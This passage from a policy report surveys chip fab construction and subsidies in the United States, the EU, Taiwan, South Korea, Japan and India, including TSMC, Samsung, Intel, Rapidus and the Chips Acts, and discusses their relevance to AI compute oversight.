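| Micron Idaho | Memory | Under construction | 2027 |
| SK Hynix Indiana | HBM packaging | Under construction | 2028 |
| Amkor Arizona | Advanced packaging | Under construction | 2028 |
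| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2nm logic or newer | Under construction | By about 2030 |
| Micron New York | Memory | Under construction | About 2030 |
| Intel Ohio | 1.8nm logic or newer | Under construction, slowed | 2030 or later |
| GlobalFoundries New York, new fabs | Mature chips | Announced | 2029 for the first |
| TSMC Texas | 2nm logic or newer | No final decision | 2031 |
| Terafab, Texas | Logic below 2nm, memory not specified | Announced | After 2028 |

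### Running, or about to run

TSMC announced its Arizona site in May 2020 as a single 5nm fab costing $12 billion. It later upgraded that fab to 4nm and raised the total to $65 billion for three fabs. In March 2025 it added $100 billion for three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, and another $100 billion in July 2026 brought the total to $265 billion. Most of this is still only planned. In May 2026 the Stimson Center counted one working fab out of six.

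Intel declared its newest Arizona fab, in Chandler, fully operational in October 2025. The fab uses Intel's 18A process, which the company places in the 1.8nm class. By node label, that is ahead of anything TSMC makes in the United States, but Intel built the fab mainly to make its own laptop and server processors. Intel has struggled to attract the large outside customers that a foundry needs.

Samsung planned to start production at its fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2024, but it had trouble finding customers, slowed the project and switched the fab to 2nm. In July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI6 chips through 2033. Texas added a $250 million grant that September, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Announced TSIF Public Listing*.

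Reports disagree on whether the Taylor fab has opened. *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported a production start by September. In November, the Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) reported that trial runs would begin in December. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* reported that full-scale production would follow in early 2027. The later reports are more likely to be right, and Farooqui's may have referred to early test wafers.

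The fab will also make AI5, an earlier Tesla chip. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) describes it as a chip for self-driving systems. These chips are for Tesla's own products, so the Taylor fab does not yet give Nvidia or Google a second source of AI chips.

### Under construction

In January 2026 TSMC moved the start of production at its delayed second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027. C.C. Wei said American customers had urged the company to hurry, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The building was complete by April.

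Even so, Taiwan will get new 3nm capacity first. TSMC plans to open another 3nm fab in Tainan in the first half of 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026).

TSMC started building its third Arizona fab in 2025, and by January 2026 it was seeking permits for a fourth fab and its first packaging plant there. The packaging plant matters for AI because logic dies made in Arizona still have to go somewhere that can join them to their memory. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building its own plant in Peoria, near TSMC's site. In October 2025 it raised its planned spending from the original $2 billion to $7 billion. Production should begin in early 2028.

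Two other projects could supply the memory. Micron expected its first new fab in Boise, Idaho, to produce wafers in mid-2027. Its New York site has moved more slowly. Micron announced it in 2022 but broke ground only in January 2026, and the first fab there should open in about 2030. SK Hynix is building a $3.9 billion plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, and *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026) includes a photograph of it under construction in August. The plant will stack and package HBM, but the memory dies will still come from South Korea.

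Intel's Ohio site has had the worst delays. The company announced it in January 2022 and hoped to start production in 2025. In February 2025 it delayed the first fab's opening to 2030 or 2031, and that July it slowed construction again to save money.

### Only announced

In November 2026 TSMC applied for a tax break on a $22.6 billion site in Brazos County, Texas, that would start producing chips at 2nm or newer in 2031. *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* (Downing, 2026) reports that about $14 billion would go to tools and equipment, mostly in 2030. TSMC could therefore prepare the land and put up the building while postponing most of the spending until it knows more about demand.

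The tax break would halve the taxable value of most of the site for ten years, but only for one part of the local school tax. GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026) reports that TSMC's estimated bill over 20 years would fall from $759 million to $405 million. The state's comptroller, who oversees its taxes, has backed the application, and the school district will hold a hearing on December 10, according to KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026). The governor and the school district both have to agree, and TSMC hasn't decided whether to build.

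One county over, Elon Musk's companies SpaceX, Tesla and xAI want to build Terafab, a site that would design, make and package chips and assemble them into systems. It would cost $55 billion to $119 billion for up to four phases and use processes below 2nm, according to the application quoted in the Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026). Construction of the first phase would run from 2026 to 2028, and the applicant would decide after each phase whether to continue.

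Musk wants Terafab to produce enough chips each year to draw one terawatt of power. The United States uses about half a terawatt of electricity on average, so running one year's chips would take about twice the country's present supply. The target is better understood as an ambition than as a production forecast.

The larger obstacle is that none of Musk's companies has run a leading-edge fab. Intel joined the project in the spring, but SpaceX's filings described only a "general framework", with the details still to be agreed. TSMC is also in talks, and Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any plant it takes part in. Musk replied that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC would at most sublease part of it, according to ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). Terafab has a site and a budget, but it has no proven way to make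 the chips unless Musk or TSMC gives way on who runs the fab, or Intel agrees to supply a process.

### Subsidies, tariffs or demand?

Politicians credit their own policies for these fabs, while chief executives credit their customers. Both have obvious reasons to do so, but the dates and amounts help separate the two causes.

The grants can't explain most of TSMC's expansion. Its $6.6 billion grant supported a $65 billion plan, and the company then quadrupled the plan without a larger grant. Amkor more than tripled its investment after its grant was settled. Grants may have mattered more at the start. Intel postponed its Ohio groundbreaking ceremony in 2022 because Congress had not yet passed the CHIPS Act. TSMC, however, chose Arizona two years before the law passed, though it was already under pressure from Washington and expected some help.

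Intel and Samsung are good evidence that a grant is not enough to keep a new fab on schedule. Both won large awards but slowed their projects because they lacked customers. Samsung sped up again after it signed a deal with Tesla.

AI demand affects how quickly companies build. In October 2026 Wei said demand was "still far above our capability today to supply", and TSMC raised its planned capital spending for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion. But demand alone doesn't explain why TSMC would build in Arizona, since it can build faster and more cheaply in Taiwan and sell the chips to the same customers. Concerns about Taiwan partly explain the choice. Wei has said he worries about whether the island will have enough electricity for TSMC's expansion, and many customers want a supply that would survive a war there.

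The tariff threat probably explains much of the rest. TSMC announced its extra $100 billion at the White House in March 2025, weeks after Trump threatened to tax foreign chips. In January 2026 the New York Times reported that TSMC would commit to at least five more fabs as part of talks on lowering tariffs on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Wei didn't respond directly to that report, but Focus Taiwan quotes him attributing the expansion to customer demand. The two explanations are compatible, because a company that needs many new fabs anyway can build some of them in the United States to please the president at relatively little extra cost.

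The 35% tax credit makes that choice much easier to defend to shareholders, and unlike the grants, it grows with the investment. Its effect is harder to see in the dates because every company gets it. TSMC's March 2025 announcement came before the increase from 25%, so the higher rate can't have been decisive.

Public money has had its clearest effect on GlobalFoundries' new fabs in New York, which depend heavily on Japanese financing that Washington arranged. Makers of mature chips, like GlobalFoundries, have thinner profits and benefit less from the AI boom, so public money has more influence on what they build. But GlobalFoundries gave up developing 7nm chips in 2018, so these fabs are unlikely to make logic dies for AI, which means they matter little for compute governance.

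State tax breaks have the least effect on which country the chips are made in. TSMC's tax break in Texas would save it about 1.6% of the cost of the site, spread over years. The Texas comptroller found that Terafab would not be built in the state without its tax break, but that finding relied partly on what the company told officials. Terafab listed Arizona, New Mexico and Nevada as alternatives, and TSMC listed Arizona, so both fabs would be under American jurisdiction whichever of these states the companies chose.

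The Trump administration wants domestic fabs to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. Taiwan's government has called moving 40% of its chip capacity "impossible", and the American target also looks out of reach given current construction schedules. Samsung's fab in Taylor and TSMC's second Arizona fab are the only large additions of leading-edge logic capacity due by then, and TSMC's will have been running for little more than a year. A new tariff or subsidy could still lead to more fabs in the 2030s, but it would come too late to add many chips by 2029.

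## What has the European Union's chips programme built?

Under the European Chips Act, in force since September 2023, national governments put up most of the public money for chip plants, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether they may spend it. The EU itself has no fund comparable to the $39 billion that Congress gave the US Commerce Department for such plants. By November 2026 the Commission had approved aid for more than 20 facilities, but the major new fabs among them will make mature chips for cars and industry, not leading AI chips.

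### How the Chips Act works

EU treaties generally forbid governments from subsidising companies in ways that distort trade between member countries, so that Germany, for example, can't outbid Portugal for every factory. The Commission judges requests for exceptions case by case, and since 2022 it has been willing to approve large subsidies, known as state aid, for chip plants that are "first of a kind" in Europe.

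To pass that test, a plant only has to bring a process or product that is new to the EU, even if the same technology has been running in Taiwan for a decade.

The Commission can block a subsidy, but it has little money of its own for fabs. Companies therefore negotiate with national governments, which favours countries with large budgets. Most of the EU's own chip money goes to research, including five pilot lines where companies can test new processes before mass production. One of the five is for logic chips below 2nm.

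### How Dresden got its €5 billion

TSMC's first European fab is under construction in Dresden, Germany. It belongs to ESMC, a joint venture owned 70% by TSMC and 10% each by the European chipmakers Bosch, Infineon and NXP. The four companies announced the project in August 2023, after Germany offered up to €5 billion in aid. The plant will cost about €10 billion, according to Reuters' *EU approves German state aid for $11 billion TSMC chip plant* (2024).

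Germany had to notify the Commission of the planned aid, and the Commission then checked whether the fab was the first of its kind. It decided that Europe had no comparable mass-production plant, according to the European Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC* (2024). The finding was fairly narrow, because GlobalFoundries already ran a foundry in the same city at 28nm and 22nm. ESMC's claim therefore depended on its particular combination of features, including a more advanced type of transistor.

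Next, the Commission had to make sure that ESMC wouldn't build the fab without the money and that Germany wasn't paying too much. It did this by calculating a funding gap. If a fab costs €10 billion and its expected profits are worth €5 billion in today's money, its owners would lose €5 billion by building it, so that is the most a government may pay. But the profit forecast comes largely from the company, which has a reason to underestimate. As a partial safeguard, ESMC agreed to share any unexpectedly high profits with Germany.

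The Commission also weighed the harm to competitors against the benefits to other Europeans. ESMC promised to take orders from any customer, to help small companies and universities use the fab, and to put urgent orders first if the EU declares a chip shortage.

The Commission approved the aid on August 20, 2024, the same day that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke at the groundbreaking ceremony. ESMC was aiming to start production by 2027 and reach its full capacity of 480,000 wafers a year by 2029, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *EU approves €5b aid for new microchip plant in Dresden*.

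ESMC's grant was half the cost of its fab, a much larger share than any American grant. But the United States also offers a 35% tax credit, and the EU has no equivalent. A company that gets the full credit and a 10% grant in the United States receives nearly as large a share of its costs as ESMC did.

### What the other approvals bought

The aid decisions have brought in more than €33 billion of public and private investment, almost a third of it in Dresden, according to the European Commission's *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*, published in November 2026. In June the Commission put investment in production facilities at over €52 billion, a figure that may include projects without an aid decision. TSMC alone plans to spend several times either amount in Arizona.

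The Commission's list of approved facilities includes sites for packaging, testing and materials as well as fabs. In June 2026, for example, the Commission approved €76 million for a Munich plant that will make testing equipment (European Commission, *Commission approves €76 million German State aid*, 2026).

Recent awards have been small. In July the Commission approved €659 million in subsidies for four German plants (Hsiao, 2026, *EU clears €659 million in German subsidies for four chip plants*). That averages about €165 million each, a thirtieth of what ESMC received. Hsiao expects the effects to reach supply chains for cars, industrial equipment and electronics.

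### Magdeburg and Saarland

Construction never began on the programme's most ambitious project. In 2023 Intel agreed to build two fabs in Magdeburg, in eastern Germany, for more than €30 billion, and Germany promised about €10 billion of aid. The fabs would have made logic chips below 2nm. Intel postponed them in September 2024, when it was losing money heavily, and cancelled them in July 2025 along with a packaging and testing plant in Poland. Intel's new chief executive said the company had invested too much, too soon, without enough demand.

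The American company Wolfspeed planned a plant of about €3 billion with the German car-parts maker ZF in the Saarland, near the French border. It would have made chips for electric cars from silicon carbide, which handles high voltages well. Sales of electric cars grew more slowly than the companies had expected. ZF pulled out, and Wolfspeed shelved the plant in October 2024 and filed for bankruptcy protection in June 2025.

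Germany was offering to pay about a third of the cost of Intel's project, which is generous by American standards. But neither Intel nor Wolfspeed could count on enough customers, the same problem that slowed Intel's and Samsung's subsidised fabs in the United States. ESMC was better placed because three of its owners buy the kind of chips it will make.

### The 20% goal

The Chips Act was supposed to help double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The share is still under 10%. *Chips act 2.0* (2026), by the European Parliamentary Research Service, which advises the EU's legislators, describes the Act's results as mixed.

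In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded that the EU was very unlikely to reach the goal, citing the Commission's own forecast that the share would rise only from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030. The Commission was responsible for just €4.5 billion of the €86 billion that the Act was supposed to mobilise by 2030, and had no authority to coordinate the national subsidies that made up much of the rest. The auditors also warned that the failure of a single large project could set back the whole programme, and three months later Intel cancelled its Magdeburg project.

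The AI boom has made the 20% goal harder to reach. The research service cites figures that put world chip sales at $796 billion in 2025 and $1.91 trillion in 2027. A tenth of the 2025 market would be about $80 billion. The same sales would be about 4% of the 2027 market, and a 20% share would require $382 billion. Much of the growth comes from AI chips and HBM, which Europe hardly makes.

The target is also a poor measure of what Europe's fabs can do. The figure of under 10% counts only the revenue of companies with headquarters in the EU, according to a footnote in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It therefore leaves out chips Intel makes in Ireland but includes those that Infineon, a German company, makes in Malaysia. Knowing which nodes the fabs in Europe run is more useful for AI oversight.

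### Could a European fab make AI chips?

| Fab | What it makes or will make | Aid approved |
|---|---|---|
| ESMC, Dresden | Logic at 28/22nm and 16/12nm | €5 billion |
| STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries, Crolles, France | Logic at 18nm and older | €2.9 billion |
| STMicroelectronics, Catania, Italy | Silicon carbide power chips | €2 billion |
| Infineon, Dresden | Power and analogue chips | €0.9 billion |
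| Intel, Leixlip, Ireland | Logic on Intel 4 and Intel 3 | None; begun in 2019 |

None of the four subsidised fabs in the table could make the logic die of a leading AI chip, which needs a process of about 5nm or newer. ESMC's fab in Dresden will come closest. Nvidia's V100, the leading AI chip of 2017, used TSMC's 12nm process, so the Dresden fab could in principle make something similar, though the HBM and advanced packaging would have to come from somewhere else. It would take about eight V100s to match one H100, and they would use more than three times as much electricity, so only a buyer who couldn't get newer chips would want them.

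Intel's Irish fab is much more capable. It uses EUV machines and makes server processors on Intel 4 and Intel 3, which Intel named to invite comparison with its rivals' 4nm and 3nm processes. It could probably make a fairly modern AI logic die, but the big American designers have built their chips around TSMC's processes and would have to redesign them for Intel's. The finished dies would still have to be sent elsewhere to have memory added.

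Some packaging may eventually happen in Europe. In December 2024 the Commission approved €1.3 billion of Italian aid for an advanced packaging plant that the Singaporean company Silicon Box plans to build in Novara. But for now, Europe's influence over AI chips comes mainly from ASML, the Dutch maker of EUV machines, and very little from its fabs.

### What Chips Act 2.0 would change

On June 3, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the Act. Its review of the Act found that Europe was good at inventing chip technology but bad at putting it into mass production. The Commission also admitted that Europe's independence had "not yet materially improved", citing the loss or delay of major projects.

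The new version focuses more on customers. The first Act mostly subsidised supply, which risks leaving fabs underused. Under the proposal, public bodies buying equipment for critical services could favour suppliers with secure sources of chips, and the Commission would bring chipmakers together with carmakers, cloud companies and other buyers.

The proposal would also loosen the "first of a kind" test. It explicitly includes chip design, materials, circuit boards and manufacturing equipment, and a plant similar to an existing one could still qualify if it reduced a dangerous dependence on imports. National authorities would have to decide on permits within 12 months. The Commission estimates that permits and design take 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing places, which would add about €625 million to the cost of a €20 billion fab.

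The largest change is a category of "strategic projects" that could receive EU money as well as national aid. *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the Commission would be able to invest directly in large cross-border projects and hopes for €120 billion of public and private investment in the industry. Front-end manufacturing means making chips on wafers, as opposed to packaging them. The headline is a little misleading, because the proposal gives a new leading-edge fab "the highest priority".

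### A European AI chip

According to the proposal, the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5nm, including AI chips. The proposed fab would combine leading-edge production with advanced packaging on one site and might begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2026) put the cost at €20 billion to €40 billion. They also suggest a memory fab for €15 billion to €30 billion and a programme to design leading-edge chips for €8 billion to €12 billion. Another project would develop European AI chips and build prototypes of whole racks, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM). For comparison, the EU's latest support for chip designers, in November 2026, was €525 million, according to Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026).

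These sums would be large for Europe but ordinary for the industry. TSMC's capital spending for 2026 alone is at least $60 billion, and BCG's estimate for building and running one 2nm fab for ten years is in the same range as the Commission's estimate for its plant.

A bigger obstacle than money is that no European company makes leading-edge logic chips. According to the annexes, the fab would need "credible technology and manufacturing partners", which probably means TSMC, Samsung or Intel. If one of them ran the fab, the EU would gain legal authority over a source of AI chips, but regulators would have no new company to monitor.

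The rules on foreign ownership seem to allow such a partner. Supported plants must belong to "domestic undertakings", according to a legal summary on Mondaq, but the proposal also treats companies as domestic if they come from countries that have opened their public procurement to the EU. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States have joined the main international agreement on procurement, but China has not.

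The annexes also require the fab to guarantee the "confidentiality, integrity and traceability of chips", especially for sensitive uses. The Commission seems mainly interested in making sure that nobody has tampered with chips for defence and infrastructure. But a fab that keeps records for that purpose would be easier to bring into a system for tracking AI chips.

### Parliament, Council and the budget

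The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must approve the proposal. It has gone to Parliament's industry committee, and the Commission presented it to a Council working group on June 22, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft proposal for a Regulation on a framework of measures* (2026). Parliament and the Council had still not agreed on December 4, when Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen urged them to do so quickly, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen presents Chips Act 2.0*.

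Some of the sharpest criticism has come from the EU's own institutions. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the evidence behind proposed laws, rejected the first impact assessment in January. It wanted to know how much independence the Commission was seeking for each type of chip, and what that would cost. The board accepted a revised version in March but still found the analysis of possible waste too thin. In November the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) found that the assessment still lacked operational objectives. Without them, it will be hard to tell in 2030 whether the second Act has done better than the first.

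Chipmakers mostly want assurances about funding. The strategic projects would rely heavily on a new European Competitiveness Fund in the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget, which is still under negotiation. In the spring, a draft report in Parliament named semiconductors in only one part of the fund, a €15 billion allocation for technology infrastructure. SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026) warned that this would limit the funding available for the new Act. *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026), by ESIA, which represents chipmakers in Europe, asks for money reserved for semiconductors. ESIA also wants looser restrictions on moving the results of EU-funded research between a company's sites in different countries. That would help companies with fabs on several continents but make it harder for the EU to keep in Europe the technology it has funded.

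## What are Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and India building?

The United States and Europe are trying to attract an industry that Taiwan and South Korea already have. Taiwanese companies hold more than 78% of the world foundry market, according to *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), and two South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Taiwanese and South Korean governments mainly want to keep what they have. Japan led the chip industry in the 1980s and is spending heavily to return to the leading edge, while India is starting almost from nothing.

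### Taiwan's newest fabs

TSMC began mass-producing 2nm chips in late 2025 in Hsinchu, near its research centre, and in Kaohsiung, a port city in southern Taiwan. TrendForce reported in April 2026 that the next full generation, A14 (1.4nm), should enter production in 2028. TSMC expects A14 to use 25% to 30% less power than 2nm at the same speed.

The older 3nm node currently matters more for AI chips because Nvidia's Rubin uses it. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its planned size, but it has made an exception for 3nm because of AI demand. It is building the new fab in Tainan and converting some of its 5nm machines in Taiwan to 3nm work. Conversion is much faster than building a fab, so Taiwan's capacity to make AI chips is growing while the foreign fabs are still under construction.

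TSMC is also expanding its packaging in Taiwan. In Chiayi, a county in the south, one advanced packaging plant is in mass production and a second is getting ready to open. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) reports that the county government announced two more in July 2026. The site was sugarcane fields until recently, and the nearest town has about 40,000 people. The infrastructure for the complex should be complete by 2031.

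Taiwan's government pays for little of this directly, but a 2023 law offers tax credits of 5% on equipment and 25% on research. TSMC spent about $6.4 billion on research in 2024, so the research credit could save it up to $1.6 billion in a year if all of that spending qualified. The credit rewards TSMC for keeping its research in Taiwan, and the newest fabs tend to go where the research is.

The state also provides land, water and electricity. When TSMC's C.C. Wei said in January that he was worried about the power supply, the economics ministry replied that there was "no need to worry". It cited its own forecasts for 2032 but gave no figures, according to Focus Taiwan.

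### The N-2 rule

Taiwan also limits the technology that TSMC can take abroad. Taiwanese chipmakers need the economics ministry's approval for large foreign investments, and officials compare the process planned for the foreign fab with the newest one in Taiwan. In the spring of 2025 officials described the limit as N-1, meaning that a foreign fab should be at least one generation behind. By the end of the year they were describing it as N-2, or at least two generations behind.

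The gap depends on whether A16 (1.6nm), TSMC's next process after 2nm, counts as a new generation. TSMC treats A16 as part of the 2nm family and calls the process after it, A14, a full step beyond 2nm. The table shows the gap both ways, using TSMC's planned dates and assuming that A16 is in production by late 2027.

| Foreign fab | Process | Start of production | Generations behind if A16 counts | Generations behind if it doesn't |
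|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | 4nm | Late 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3nm | Second half of 2027 | 2 | 1 |
| Kumamoto, second fab | 3nm | December 2028 | 3 | 2 |
| Arizona, third fab | 2nm | By about 2030 | 2 or more | 1 or more |

The first Arizona fab was one generation behind when it opened, because TSMC's newest process was then 3nm. It is now two behind, because TSMC has since moved to 2nm in Taiwan. When the second Arizona fab opens, it will be two generations behind, as the N-2 rule requires, only if A16 counts as a separate generation. Taiwan could therefore approve TSMC's planned American fabs and still say that the rule holds.

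It is hard to tell whether the rule has changed any of TSMC's decisions, because the company would start new processes near its research centre anyway, and its planned delays between Taiwan and Arizona are longer than the rule seems to require. TSMC began 3nm production in Taiwan at the end of 2022, almost five years before Arizona is due to do so. The rule would be tested if American customers or officials persuaded TSMC to bring new processes to Arizona sooner.

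Even a strictly applied N-2 rule would do less to keep AI chip production in Taiwan than phone chip production. Apple was already getting 2nm chips from TSMC in 2026, the year Nvidia planned to start shipping Rubin on 3nm. If AI chips stay one node behind phone chips, a foreign fab two generations behind TSMC's newest process will be only one generation behind the process used for the best AI chips.

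### South Korea's memory plants

South Korea relies on tax credits more than grants. Since 2025, a large company has been able to deduct 20% of its spending on chip plants from its tax bill, up from 15%, and at least 30% of its research spending. A company needs profits to use these credits, which is no problem for Samsung and SK Hynix during a memory shortage but would be a problem in a slump.

Much of the new construction in South Korea is for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix's new M15X fab in Cheongju, in the centre of the country, makes the memory dies. In January 2026 the company announced a 19 trillion won ($13 billion) packaging plant nearby, due to be finished at the end of 2027. Samsung is building another large memory fab at Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, which should open in 2028.

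South Korean HBM also depends partly on Taiwan. Each stack sits on a base die, which controls the memory above it. In the newest HBM, the base die is a fairly advanced logic chip. SK Hynix buys it from TSMC, while Samsung can make its own. TrendForce lists HBM base dies among the uses of TSMC's 3nm process.

The largest project is at Yongin, which has two separate sites. SK Hynix is already building memory fabs on one and aims to open the first in 2027. Samsung plans six fabs on the other, for memory and for other companies' logic chips. Work on Samsung's site was due to start in October 2026 so that the company could begin its first fab there by 2028 (Ko, 2026, *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks*).

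The government wants Samsung's site complete by 2040, seven years earlier than first planned, and has halved the usual time for administrative procedures. But by the end of September only 43% of the landowners had accepted its compensation offers, and the rest were asking for more. Archaeologists were also surveying 27 places on the site for buried remains.

### Moving fabs towards the power

Yongin's enormous demand for electricity led to calls in 2025 to move the fabs to the south. The government decided to keep Yongin and add a second cluster in the southwest. On June 29, 2026, it announced an 800 trillion won ($532 billion) plan under which Samsung and SK Hynix would each build two memory fabs there (Wang 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix to build KRW800 trillion chip hub*). That is more than $130 billion per fab, several times the price of even a very expensive one, so the total presumably includes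 many years of equipment and other plants.

Power is only one reason for choosing the southwest. Fan (2026), in *South Korea bets on southwest semiconductor cluster, but key hurdles remain*, also cites the concentration of industry around Seoul and political pressure to develop other regions. The southwest is a stronghold of President Lee Jae Myung's party, and the government wants mass production to start by 2030, before his single term ends.

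Samsung and SK Hynix had preferred to keep expanding at Yongin, where they already have suppliers. The government's schedule is also very tight. The chosen site in Gwangju is a working air base that the South Korean and American air forces share. Nam (2026) reported in July, in *Tight timeline puts southwestern chip cluster plan at risk*, that moving the base required a local referendum and talks with Washington, after neighbouring towns had refused to take it for more than a decade. A vice minister said preparation had taken seven to nine years at Yongin and should take two or three in the southwest.

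The southwest may not have enough power either. Officials are counting on solar and wind farms, the Hanbit nuclear plant and possibly new reactors. In Yonhap's *Presidential official refutes electricity supply concerns over Honam chip cluster plan* (2026), a senior presidential official rejected doubts about the supply, but experts in Chiang's *Power and water constraints cast doubt on South Korea's Honam memory cluster* (2026) questioned whether the region could supply enough electricity or water. A fab runs all night, when solar panels produce nothing, and nobody can build a reactor by 2030. The government is also considering taking over a dam from the city of Gwangju so that it can raise the dam sooner.

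The 2030 target looks unrealistic. If the plan succeeds, it will move some memory production to sites a few hours' drive from Seoul, but the same two companies will still run it under the same government.

### TSMC in Kumamoto

Japan pays large grants, and TSMC has been one of the main recipients. Its first Japanese fab opened in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, at the end of 2024 with up to ¥476 billion in aid. Sony, Toyota and the car-parts maker Denso own small stakes in it. Kumamoto has plentiful groundwater and a large Sony plant that makes camera and phone image sensors, which need the kind of logic chips TSMC makes there.

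TSMC planned a second fab in Kumamoto, next to its first, for chips at 6nm and older nodes. In February 2026 it changed the plan to 3nm because it expected more demand from AI. Japan's economy ministry approved the change on October 16, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社, *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格*, 2026). The fab should begin production in December 2028 and would be the first to make 3nm chips in Japan.

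The approved first phase of the new fab is for 6,000 wafers a month, down from about 48,000 in the old plan. The ministry says TSMC is making fewer wafers in order to make better chips. TSMC plans to expand later, but how much depends on what Japan pays. The ministry originally planned ¥732 billion ($4.6 billion) of aid for the second fab and has asked for money in the 2027 budget.

Even at 6,000 wafers a month, the Kumamoto fab could supply about two million AI chips a year if it made nothing else, before allowing for defects. This assumes that each wafer has room for roughly 60 of the largest logic dies and that each chip uses two of them, as Nvidia's Rubin does. In practice, some of the wafers will probably go to phones, cars and other products, and the dies for AI chips would have to be packaged outside Kumamoto.

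TSMC has dropped the 12nm to 16nm production it planned for the first Kumamoto fab. The fab will make only 22nm to 28nm chips, and its capacity has been cut from 55,000 wafers a month to 45,000. Japan's newest chips and its mature ones will therefore come from neighbouring buildings, so a reference to "the Kumamoto fab" that doesn't name the node could mean either.

Japan is also subsidizing memory production. Micron is expanding in Hiroshima to make HBM, with up to about ¥500 billion in government support, and expects to start shipping it around 2028.

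### Rapidus

Japan's riskiest project is Rapidus, a company that Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and five other Japanese firms founded in 2022 to make 2nm chips. It licensed the basic technology from the American company IBM, which had built 2nm transistors in a laboratory but doesn't mass-produce chips. Rapidus chose to build in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido, for its land, water and potential for renewable energy.

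Rapidus's founders put in very little money. Japan's government has supplied ¥2.6 trillion (about $16 billion), according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026), more than twice what it set aside for TSMC's two Kumamoto fabs. The latest ¥150 billion, supplied in June 2026, went partly towards 1.4nm research, Chiang reported in *Japan injects JPY150B into Rapidus to push for 2nm production by 2027* (2026).

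Rapidus installed its first EUV machine in December 2024 and showed a working 2nm transistor in July 2025. *Rapidus expands Hokkaido chip hub with packaging and analysis* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company is also adding advanced packaging beside its trial line. An AI chip would need this packaging.

A company that can make working transistors is still far from making a working chip. A logic chip keeps the data it is using in SRAM, a fast memory built into the die. Each SRAM cell usually needs six closely matched transistors, and an advanced chip has hundreds of millions of cells. In November 2026, people familiar with the project said Rapidus could not yet make usable SRAM and was at least several months behind, according to 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026). They said it had needed stable SRAM production by the summer to stay on schedule. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus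 reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, also thought the delay put mass production in 2027 at risk.

On December 3 Rapidus postponed its most advanced chips, which are for AI data centres, to the year starting in April 2028 or later, according to 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei. Rapidus still plans to start making simpler 2nm chips, for uses such as cars and robots, between October 2027 and March 2028. The immediate cause of the delay is that the process design kit for the AI chips needs major changes. Customers need this kit, a set of rules and models, before they can design a chip for a particular fab, so they will start their designs later too.

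Rapidus blames the delay on its customers. A spokesperson said chip designers were asking for more because AI was advancing fast, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026). This may well be true, but the SRAM problem is probably at least as important. If it is as bad as the November reports suggest, the date for the simpler chips is also in doubt, because they need SRAM too.

Rapidus is also short of orders. In July it had about 60 potential customers, but none had committed to buying in volume, according to James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. Some designers of AI chips, including Tenstorrent of the United States and Preferred Networks of Japan, have agreed to work with it, but they are small compared with Nvidia or Google. A large customer would want to see good yields before ordering, but Rapidus needs large orders to get the practice that improves yields. TSMC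 has had decades to improve its yields and already makes 2nm chips in quantity.

Rapidus matters more for AI oversight than its likely output suggests. The Kumamoto fabs give Japan legal authority over another part of TSMC, while Rapidus, if it succeeded, would be a new company able to make the logic dies for AI chips, with its own records and customers. Few companies have managed this, and the events of late 2026 make it look unlikely before the end of the decade.

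### India

India's government launched the India Semiconductor Mission in December 2021 with 760 billion rupees (about $10 billion). It pays half the cost of an approved plant, and state governments often add another fifth or more. No other large programme covers as large a share of the cost. Micron, for example, agreed to pay at most $825 million, or 30%, of the cost of a $2.75 billion memory assembly and testing plant in the state of Gujarat.

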